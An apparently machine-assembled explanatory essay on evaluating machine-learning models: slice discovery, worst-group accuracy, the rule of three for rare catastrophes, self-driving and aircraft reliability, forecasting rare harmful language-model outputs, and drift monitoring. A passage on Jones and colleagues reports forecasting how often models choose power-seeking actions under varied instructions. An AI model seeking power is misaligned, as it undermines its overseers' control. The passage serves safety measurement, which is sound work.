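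A slice can mislead even when all its cases share a feature. In a made-up example, a model detects 70% of stop signs, whether or not there is snow. It misses 30 of 100 signs in snowy photographs, and an algorithm groups 20 of those misses with 5 of the signs it detected. Every photograph in the group shows snow and the model's accuracy on the group is 20%, yet snow has no effect on its accuracy overall. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats discovered slices as hypotheses to be checked against all the cases that fit the description. The number of slices can also mislead. In *HiBug2* (2025), repairing one slice also improved performance on overlapping slices, so a list of twenty failing slices may describe far fewer faults.

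### Worst-group accuracy

Once an organisation has a list of slices, it can report the lowest score alongside the average. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum of accuracy₁, accuracy₂, …

Worst-group accuracy is a tail metric, meaning it measures the worst outcomes instead of the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured it on three tasks where a misleading clue usually points to the right answer. In one, the clue is the background, because water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land.

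| Task | Smallest group in the training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | Water birds on land, 1.2% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | Blond men, 0.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Sentences that follow and contain a negation, 0.7% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These models were at least 99.9% accurate on their training data even in the worst group, so the failure did not show up in the training results. Sagawa and colleagues then trained models to do as well as possible on whichever group was worst, and stopped training before the models fitted the data perfectly. On the hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.1% to 88.3% while average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.8%. Anyone choosing between the two models by average accuracy would have picked the one that got most of the worst group wrong.

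Worst-group accuracy depends on which groups are listed. Merging blond men with blond women could raise it without any change to the model, so a report of worst-group accuracy has to include the list.

### What discovery found in 22,281 chest X-rays

Makers of medical AI seldom publish results for even basic slices of patients. A review cited in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 19% of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with results by age group, and fewer than 4% with information on race or ethnicity. In October 2026, Bissoto and colleagues published what may be the most thorough test so far of whether slice discovery can fill such gaps.

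Researchers trained a model to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on a public set of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually rich records. On the 22,281 test images, its accuracy was 0.87, its sensitivity 0.47 and its specificity 0.94. They then ran a simplified version of Domino that ignores the true labels, so a hospital could also use it on new patients without a confirmed diagnosis. It sorted the images into 15 subgroups of between 223 and 4,354 images.

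| | 15 discovered subgroups | 17 subgroups from recorded attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| Subgroups whose accuracy differed significantly from the rest | 11 | 8 |

To rule out chance findings, Bissoto and colleagues compared each subgroup with all the other images and divided the difference in accuracy by its standard error. With 15 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. They also formed the subgroups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another. This separation matters at least as much, because a group that did badly by luck in the first set would not be expected to do badly in the second.

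The differences are almost certainly not due to chance, but the two ranges make them look more serious than they are. The model is much better at recognising normal hearts than enlarged ones, so its accuracy is lower in subgroups where enlarged hearts are common. Even if its sensitivity and specificity were the same for everyone, accuracy would range from about 0.90 in a subgroup where 8% have the condition to about 0.65 where 61% do. Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge this effect but cite the large differences in sensitivity and specificity as evidence that it is not the full explanation.

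That evidence is partly circular, because the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the subgroups. In the worst subgroup, the model flagged nearly every image, which gave a sensitivity of 0.98, a specificity of 0.02 and an accuracy of 0.61. When every image in a group is flagged, accuracy equals the share of flags that are correct, which is the positive predictive value. Across the whole test set that value is a little under 60%, so the subgroup's accuracy mostly reflects the model's overall positive predictive value.

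In one subgroup, made up largely of men with a high body mass index, sensitivity was only 0.10 ± 0.10, so a hospital might send such patients' X-rays straight to a specialist. Another subgroup, with an accuracy of 0.76, contained many patients with pacemakers, although the records didn't mention the pacemakers. In a separate check, the researchers added two artificial marks to the X-rays to mislead the model, and the algorithm separated all four combinations without any information about the marks.

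Some subgroups remained unexplained. For example, two had similar recorded attributes but differed by 6 points in accuracy. When Bissoto and colleagues repeated the analysis with embeddings from a biomedical model, they found gaps of similar size but different subgroups. Four of the new subgroups were associated with lung disease, while none of the original ones were. An analysis of this kind therefore produces only one of several possible lists of subgroups.

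### Small slices and many comparisons

Ten cases were enough in the opening example only because accuracy fell by 65 points. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, examined a benchmark of 253 answers that Japanese companies gave to investors, graded from strong refusal to strong commitment. Only two of the answers are strong refusals, so a model's accuracy on that class can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, with a standard error of up to 35 points. Chang and colleagues excluded worst-class accuracy from their comparison because they had decided beforehand to use it only if the smallest class had at least 50 cases. Even with 50 cases, the standard error can be as large as 7 points.

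Taking the lowest of many scores makes the noise worse. If a model's true accuracy is 95% on each of 20 slices of 50 cases, there is an 89% chance that at least one slice will score 90% or lower and a 54% chance that one will score 88% or lower. A manager who looks only at the worst slice will usually see a problem that doesn't exist, and next quarter it will probably appear in another slice.

Organisations can decide in advance which slices to report, give a margin of error for each, and retest any surprising result on fresh cases. They can also deliberately check extra cases from small slices. Getting 50 cases from a 1% slice takes about 5,000 checks with random sampling, but only 50 if the cases can be identified beforehand. Weighting each slice by its true share then keeps the overall figure correct. Pooling data from several quarters also provides more cases per slice, but it delays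 any warning of a problem.

Strict corrections for multiple comparisons also make real faults in small slices harder to detect. If missing a fault would do far more harm than investigating a false alarm, a looser threshold followed by a second check is probably better.

### Unequal scores and fairness

A real difference in scores between groups still doesn't prove that a model is unfair or badly made. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally score differently on groups whose data differ. Suppose half the patients in group A have a 10% risk of a disease and half have a 90% risk. In group B, the risks are 30% and 70%. A model that knows every patient's exact risk and predicts the likelier outcome will be right 90% of the time in group A and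 70% in group B. The disease is equally common in both groups, and no model could improve on either score without more information about the patients.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest a controlled comparison. The evaluator picks a factor that might explain the gap, such as the patients' symptoms, and weights the whole population to match the group on that factor. If the model then does equally well on both, the difference in symptoms accounts for the gap. In the X-ray study, accuracy was 0.91 for patients under 60 and 0.84 for older ones. Enlarged hearts may well be more common among the older patients, but sensitivity and specificity were also lower for them, so weighting by diagnosis alone would probably not remove the whole gap.

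This method can hide a model's faults. If a model does badly on certain symptoms because its training data included few patients who had them, it will do equally badly on the weighted population, and the gap will seem not to be the model's fault. Equal scores can also mislead. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group and the model learns from their diagnoses, it can score equally well in every group while missing the same patients the doctors missed.

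Whether a gap is unfair is a separate question from whether the model is safe to use. Even if no better model is possible, doctors in group B get a wrong answer 30% of the time, and they need to know that before they rely on the model.

### What slicing cannot find

Slicing can only reveal a pattern that somebody has recorded or suspected, or that an algorithm can detect. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that hospital records omit many properties of the image signal. Searching a model's own internal representation may not help, because training teaches a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to its task. Consistent with this, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that on ordinary photographs, slices based on the classifier's own representation were nearly 15 points less precise than slices based on outside embeddings.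 But outside embeddings can miss patterns too, as the two different sets of X-ray subgroups suggest.

Some clinically important groups may not differ in the images at all, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call testing for hidden stratification necessary but not sufficient. Slicing also cannot detect a group that is missing from the data, such as patients at a hospital that has only just started using the model, or failures too rare to form a slice. It does little to reveal errors that have nothing in common, because they are spread across the slices and every score looks acceptable.

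## How many cases must be checked before a rare catastrophe would show?

An organisation can use a short calculation to find how many cases it must check to rule out a failure too rare to form a slice.

### The rule of three

Suppose an organisation checks n independent cases and finds no catastrophic failure. If the true failure rate is p, each check comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

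(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n independent checks without a catastrophic failure, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 1,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.3%. If people then use the model ten million times, those checks are compatible with up to 30,000 catastrophic failures.

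| Clean checks | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

To bring the upper limit on expected failures down to one, the organisation has to check three times as many cases as the model will ever handle, which is infeasible for a popular chatbot. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day, but ruling out a rate that high takes three million checks without a failure.

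The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. If one catastrophe turns up, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so establishing the same limit takes 58% more cases. Ordinary mistakes don't affect the calculation. A model that gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, with no catastrophe among its 50 errors, has the same 0.3% limit as a model that gets all 1,000 right. Banks have the same difficulty estimating default rates for loan portfolios in which almost nobody has defaulted.

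### Aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli studied programs that control systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. Such systems have traditionally had to keep the probability of failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, the average time to the first failure is ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and a single failure is a poor basis for an estimate.

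Even if programmers fix every bug they find, testing a program until it is reliable enough could take tens or hundreds of thousands of years. Butler and Finelli estimated this by extrapolating from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A program that receives ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted trend reached that level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

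Redundancy can make catastrophic failures rarer, but how much rarer depends on how often the redundant programs fail together. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in ten billion uses. If the second program also fails in one of every hundred cases where the first does, they fail together once in ten million uses, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates. The same doubt applies when a developer uses a second AI model to screen the outputs of the first.

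Butler and Finelli's conclusion is about real-time systems, and they allow an exception for slow ones. If a program received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 16 days. Many AI models are more like this program than like a flight computer, since they make each decision in moments and can run on stored cases overnight. But, as Butler and Finelli also mention, somebody has to determine whether each answer was right, and that often takes longer than producing it.

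Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful, and shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Ashmore thinks safety standards are unlikely to require such numbers because getting them won't always be practical, so engineers who only follow the standards may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with Littlewood's view, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are relatively modest.

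### Test-driving

Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, did the equivalent calculations for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had caused 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
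| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The top row uses the rule of three, dividing 3 by the death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures, however rare they are, and this fleet would need 400 years to record that many deaths. The bottom row assumes that the cars are 20% safer and gives the test an 80% chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock considered improvements in the death rate from 5% to 90% and found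 none that a fleet of 100 could demonstrate in a practical amount of time.

Ten years later, one company has nearly driven the minimum distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports over 270 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. At the national human rate, about three people would have died over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just be enough. (The comparison is rough, because the national rate covers all roads and Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways.)

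Waymo's evidence is much stronger for accidents that happen more often. The most serious category on Waymo's data page combines deaths with serious injuries. Over 220.6 million miles to March 2026, human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes by Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars had about three. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. An independent study, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for humans, over roughly 50 million miles. That is about 64 crashes instead of about 203, which is enough for a comparison, but human drivers would be expected to cause only about half a death over the same distance.

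Deaths from the usual kinds of accident seem likely to have fallen by a similar proportion, especially as serious injuries fell by more than minor ones. But Kalra and Paddock warn of new kinds of crash, such as those caused by cyberattacks, and a good record in ordinary traffic is weak evidence about those.

Their calculations also ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions. It treats how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had as the more realistic question.

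Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a model has no catastrophic fault, and think there is a 10% chance of one that causes a failure once in 10,000 uses. After 1,000 clean checks, the chance of the fault has fallen only to 9.1%, because a fault that rare would probably not have shown up anyway. After 30,000 clean checks, it is about half a percent. If the engineers had started at 50%, the same 30,000 checks would leave them at about 5%. Good prior evidence therefore helps a great deal, but it has to come from outside the test. According to the post, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

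### Tail metrics

Worst-group accuracy is a tail metric for groups. For individual cases, the simplest tail metric is the largest loss observed. Another is a percentile, such as the loss that only 1% of cases exceed. A third is the average loss in the worst fraction of cases, which people in finance call expected shortfall or conditional value at risk:

tail average = total loss in the worst k cases ÷ k

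where k is, for example, 1% of all cases.

Two systems can have the same average loss but lose in different ways. System A loses 1 unit on every use. System B loses 1,000 units once in 1,000 uses and nothing otherwise.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1 | 1 |
| Uses without any loss | 0% | 99.9% |
| 99th percentile of loss | 1 | 0 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of uses | 1 | 100 |
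| Average loss in the worst 0.1% of uses | 1 | 1,000 |

The worst 1% of 1,000 uses is ten uses. For System B, one of these has a loss of 1,000 and the other nine have none, so the average loss is 100. The percentile is misleading because B's only loss lies beyond it, which makes B look safer than A. Accuracy is even more misleading, because if any loss counts as an error, A scores 0% and B scores 99.9%.

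Most organisations have reason to care which of the two systems they use, though somebody who cares only about total harm over millions of uses could reasonably be indifferent. Suppose a company earns 2 units per use and starts with 500 in reserve. With System A, it gains 1 unit every time, so its reserve keeps growing. With System B, there is a 22% chance that the big loss arrives within the first 249 uses, before the company can afford it. Deaths and other irreversible harms are a further reason to consider rare, severe outcomes, even when the averages match.

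Switching from accuracy to a tail metric fixes what the report measures, but the check must still include enough uses for rare losses to appear. In a check of 1,000 uses, there is a 37% chance that System B shows no loss, and then its mean loss, maximum loss and tail average are all zero.

### Forecasting from near misses

One way round the shortage is to get more out of each test than a pass or a fail. Language models make this possible, because they usually choose their words partly at random. Ask a model the same question many times and it may refuse 9,999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures that the test itself is too small to show. Their method has four steps:

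1. **Measure each query.** For every test query, they measure the elicitation probability, meaning the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can sample many answers and count, or calculate the probability of one particular answer directly from the model.
2. **Transform the probabilities.** Each probability p becomes a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which spreads very small probabilities out along a usable scale.
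3. **Fit a line to the top.** The statistics of extreme values suggests that, at the high end, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above s is roughly a straight line, a × s + b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores.
4. **Extend the line.** In a deployment with n queries, the highest score should be about the one that a share of 1/n of queries exceeds. They read that score off the line and turn it back into a probability.

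The straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in a thousand has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, and for the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 2,400. A tester who took one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

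The worst query is not the only thing that matters. The chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour, with one answer to each, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 300,000 queries each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, this comes to 95%, although no single query looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Anthropic models from 2024, using 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse tests. Across a wider range of test sizes, starting from as few as 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, as they appear to, the 28% that missed were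 wrong by an average factor of at least about 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

These forecasts are impressive, but a factor of ten is a lot when someone is deciding whether to release a product. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Separately, Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions given to a model and forecast how often it would choose actions such as seeking power. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 0.05 on average,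 but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may behave differently when it is free to act.

### Sampling the same prompt many times

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also asks each question repeatedly, but counts failures without extrapolating. Broadwater gave four models the same 90 safety prompts, first three times each, as an ordinary benchmark might, and then 100 times each. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower after 100 tries than after three. This is expected, because a prompt that causes a failure 2% of the time has a 94% chance of producing no failures in three answers, but only a 13% chance in 100.

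The gap between the models depended on what counted as a failure. Google's Gemma 3N gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B 1.3%, a ratio of about four. When Broadwater also counted answers that should have been refusals, the rates were 19.5% and 1.7%, a ratio of about eleven. Counting gibberish answers as well raised GPT-OSS's rate to 7.8% and cut the ratio to 2.5. An organisation has to decide which of these failures to count before it multiplies a rate by the expected number of uses.

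All these rates are above 1%, so counting is enough to measure them, and three answers per prompt already give a fair estimate of a model's average. The extra answers mainly show which prompts are unreliable. If a catastrophe occurs once in a million answers, measuring its rate by counting would take millions of answers.

### Spending the samples where failures are likely

Liu and colleagues try to make each sample count for more. Their method, which they adapted from physics simulations, works on answers that the model has only partly written:

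1. Start a fixed number of answers and give each an equal weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Let the model extend every answer a little, then sort the partial answers into groups that seem similarly likely to end in failure.
3. Give each group about the same number of places. Copy answers in groups that have few, drop answers in groups that have many, and share out each group's total weight among the answers it now holds.
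4. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that failed.

Because each group keeps its total weight, the estimate is correct on average even when the sorting is poor, though poor sorting makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story from a harmless opening about 1.24 times in 100,000. Sorting first by the model's internal state and later by a toxicity score matched the precision of about twice as many direct samples. Sorting by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling, because a half-written story often gives no sign of whether it will become toxic.

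A twofold gain in efficiency is useful but modest. Each run used 14,336 samples, and the spread between runs was larger than the probability being measured, so a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The experiments on larger models covered harmful answers with probabilities of roughly 0.25% to 4%, which are too high to count as rare here.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied much rarer events. They estimated the chance that a small model's next word, or part of a word, would be one particular choice, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. An earlier group had established the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, which is feasible only because the models are tiny.

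Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one in ten of the model's internal states passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through six thresholds, the final event has a probability of one in a million. Each step only has to find events that occur one time in ten. Competing methods that searched for an input that triggers the event often found none and estimated the probability as zero. Another method, which recombined pieces of internal states as if they were independent, tended to overestimate it.

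To compare these methods, somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is. The usual formulas break down when an estimate is exactly zero, so Parulekar and Liu score an estimate p of a true probability q by

∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small number ε keeps the score finite when p is zero, and α sets how heavily the score penalizes guessing too low relative to guessing too high. With ε left out, the score penalizes an estimate ten times too low as much as one ten times too high when α is 1.5, and 4.8 times as much when α is 2. The choice of α changed the ranking. Parulekar and Liu's method did best or tied for best when the two errors counted equally, but the method that guessed too high won when underestimates counted more. For a catastrophe, it is probably sensible to prefer the method that exaggerates the risk, as long as the false alarms are tolerable.

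### Where the calculations fail

The rule of three requires independent checks, but checks often come in clusters. If 1,000 checked answers come from 50 conversations of 20 answers each, and outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the answers provide about as much information as 95 independent checks. The upper limit is then about 3%, not 0.3%. Broadwater's 9,000 answers per model come from only 90 prompts, so they are much better evidence about those prompts than about others. Broadwater allows for this in one analysis by resampling whole prompts when calculating margins of error. Failures in use can cluster too. A fault that affects every copy of a model on the same day may do far more damage than the same number of failures spread over a year.

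The checked cases also have to be a random sample of real use. Suppose that all catastrophic failures come from one kind of request, which makes up 10% of real use but only 1% of a 1,000-case test. Ten clean checks of that kind are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, which would be 2.6% of all uses. If the organisation knows that all the danger lies in 1% of requests, it can check 1,000 of those instead. The limit for the model as a whole then falls to 0.003%, a hundred times lower than for a random sample of the same size, but this holds only if the other 99% of requests are harmless.

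Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and users find new purposes for it. A developer can reduce the mismatch by measuring rates in live traffic, though last month's traffic may not resemble next month's. Changes to the model cause a similar problem. For example, if a car's software changes partway through a road test, the total distance driven is weaker evidence about the car now on the road.

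Forecasting methods need a tail that continues smoothly, and Jones and colleagues extend a line through ten points by up to three orders of magnitude. They did not test it at the scale of a real chatbot, which would have required generating millions or billions of queries. The line can also fail if a model misbehaves only when a request contains one particular phrase. Every query without the phrase has an elicitation probability near zero, so the ten highest scores do not reveal the trigger, and more queries of the same kind would not help. Parulekar and Liu encountered a milder form of this problem when the distribution they had fitted to the model's internal states did not match the real one in the tail, which caused some of their worst underestimates.

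All these methods need a definition of the failure and a way to recognise it. If the checker misses half of the real failures, the upper limit after n clean checks doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a failure that occurs once in a million answers will come with about 100 false alarms, which somebody has to read. Definitions also change. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story and reused their existing samples, their method's estimates were within 1% to 14% of the truth. Two rival methods, which steer the model towards one chosen failure, gave estimates about 60% too low because they had rarely sampled the stories that the wider definition added. Keeping ordinary samples therefore helps protect against having defined the failure too narrowly, although somebody still has to think of the new kind of failure before looking for it.

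## Would a quarterly accuracy figure reveal that conditions have changed?

A model can pass every check and then be used on cases unlike those it was built or tested on, a difference researchers call a distribution shift. The shift may affect the inputs, the base rate, or the relation between input and outcome. The hospital with the infection model can illustrate all three.

### Different inputs, a different base rate, a changed relation

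Suppose the hospital opens a ward for the elderly, and the share of patients over 80 rises from 10% to 30%. Patients of the same age with the same test results are as likely to have an infection as before, so only the mix of patients has changed. But the model is right for 86% of patients over 80 and 96% of younger ones, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 93%.

Suppose an outbreak raises the base rate from 1% to 5%. Infected patients look the same as those before the outbreak, but there are more of them.

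Finally, suppose a new strain infects 100 in every 10,000 patients without causing any of the signs that the model uses. Their records look healthy, but a healthy-looking record no longer means what it did. (A model can also cause such a change itself, if people act on its predictions.)

| Per 10,000 patients | Before | Outbreak | New strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | 100 | 500 | 200 |
| Flags | 560 | 861 | 560 |
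| Missed infections | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.4% | 94.0% |

Accuracy falls by a point at most, while missed infections rise five- or sixfold.

The hospital can spot the older patients from its records, without knowing who was infected. The outbreak shows up indirectly, because the model raises more flags. If sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the hospital can even work out the new base rate from

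share flagged = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

With 8.61% of patients flagged, the formula gives a disease prevalence of 5%. But if the flags rose because a new laboratory machine gives higher readings, the same formula indicates an outbreak that never happened. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites research showing that confusing the two can worsen a model's calibration, because someone adjusts the probabilities for the wrong change.

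The new strain changes neither the records nor the flags, so a monitor that looks only at those cannot detect it. Detecting it requires finding out which patients were infected.

### How a quarter dilutes two bad weeks

Even an organisation that knows all the outcomes can lose a shift in the average. Suppose a model handles the same number of cases every week, and its accuracy is 95% for eleven weeks and 80% for the last two. The quarterly figure is

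(11 × 95% + 2 × 80%) ÷ 13 = 92.7%

The error rate has quadrupled from 5% to 20%, but the reported quarterly accuracy of 92.7% implies an error rate of only 7.3%. With 1,000 checks a quarter, an alert reader would notice that this accuracy is unusually low. With 200, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the drop from 95% could easily be chance.

A reader can't tell from a quarterly accuracy figure what happened during the quarter. If a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% two weeks before the end of a 13-week quarter, the quarterly figure is 92.7%. The figure would be the same if accuracy had been 92.7% all quarter, or 95% except for a single week at 65%. If nobody fixes the fault, the first quarterly figure of 80% arrives fifteen weeks after the drop. If the true outcomes take more than two weeks to come in, the first report includes no cases from after the drop and still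 shows 95%. The lag is far longer for loans, which may default a year or more after approval.

Pooling can hide a change in the inputs too. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Their monitor detected no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but when they moved a 14-day window through the same period, it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

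### Detection delay and false alarms

Shorter windows reduce the dilution but contain fewer cases, so their accuracy figures vary more by chance. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between detection delay (the time from a change to the alarm), false alarms and missed changes. A monitor can easily do well on one of these by doing badly on another. One measure of delay in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts only the changes that a monitor detected, so a monitor that detects one change immediately and misses nine others gets a perfect score for delay.

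Checking accuracy more often produces more false alarms, just as testing many slices does. If somebody tests each week's accuracy at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49% over a quarter and 93% over a year. Testing the quarter's running average each week lowers the chance to roughly one in five over thirteen weeks, because successive averages share most of their cases. But the running average is slow to show a change, since by week 12 a single bad week makes up only a twelfth of it.

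### A test that runs after every case

A sequential test is designed for continuous checking. One of the oldest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites studies that have applied it to medical AI. For the model above, it works like this:

1. Choose the normal error rate, 5%, and an error rate that would be serious, say 20%.
2. Start a score at zero. For every checked case that the model got wrong, add ln(0.20/0.05), or 1.39. For every case it got right, add ln(0.80/0.95), which is −0.17.
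3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches 10.6.

One error raises the score by about as much as eight correct answers lower it, so the score tends to climb only if more than about 11% of answers are wrong. At the normal error rate, it keeps falling back to zero. The threshold of 10.6 is the natural logarithm of 40,000, which guarantees an average of at least 40,000 checks between false alarms, or ten years at 1,000 checks a quarter.

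When the error rate jumps to 20%, the score rises by 0.14 per case on average and reaches the threshold after about 76 cases, or roughly a week's worth. The alarm therefore comes about a week before the quarter ends and doesn't require a quarterly average.

The test works better than repeatedly checking an average because step 3 discards old successes. If the score is near zero after eleven good weeks, those weeks can't offset two bad ones that follow. The threshold also allows for a check after every case, so checking more often does not produce more false alarms.

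A plain weekly figure would detect a fall this large almost as well as the sequential test. With 77 checks a week and a similar false alarm rate, it would catch the fall in the first week about nine times in ten. The sequential test is more useful for smaller, lasting falls, because it adds up evidence from weeks that each look normal, but somebody has to tune it for them. With the settings above, a fall from 95% to 92% could go unnoticed for years. Setting the serious error rate at 10% instead of 20%, with the same guarantee against false alarms, cuts the expected delay in detecting that fall to roughly 1,300 checks, or about four months.

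*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a way to monitor a model using margins of error that stay valid however often someone checks. The method raises an alarm only if the model's errors have increased significantly, so it can ignore a harmless change in the inputs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay in detecting a change shrinks as the harm grows.

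How well these tests work can depend heavily on tuning. *What Changed?* (2026) compared several established detectors on artificial data after adjusting each, where possible, so that it raised no false alarms on unchanging data. Two of them, DDM and EDDM, raised false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, avoided them only at a threshold where it missed every change in one set of tests. Another detector, ADWIN, missed 60% of the changes in that set. A betting test did better, raising no false alarms but taking 20% longer to detect changes. In this test, an imaginary gambler bets at fair odds that errors have increased, and a large fortune counts as evidence that they have.

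### Monitors that work without outcomes

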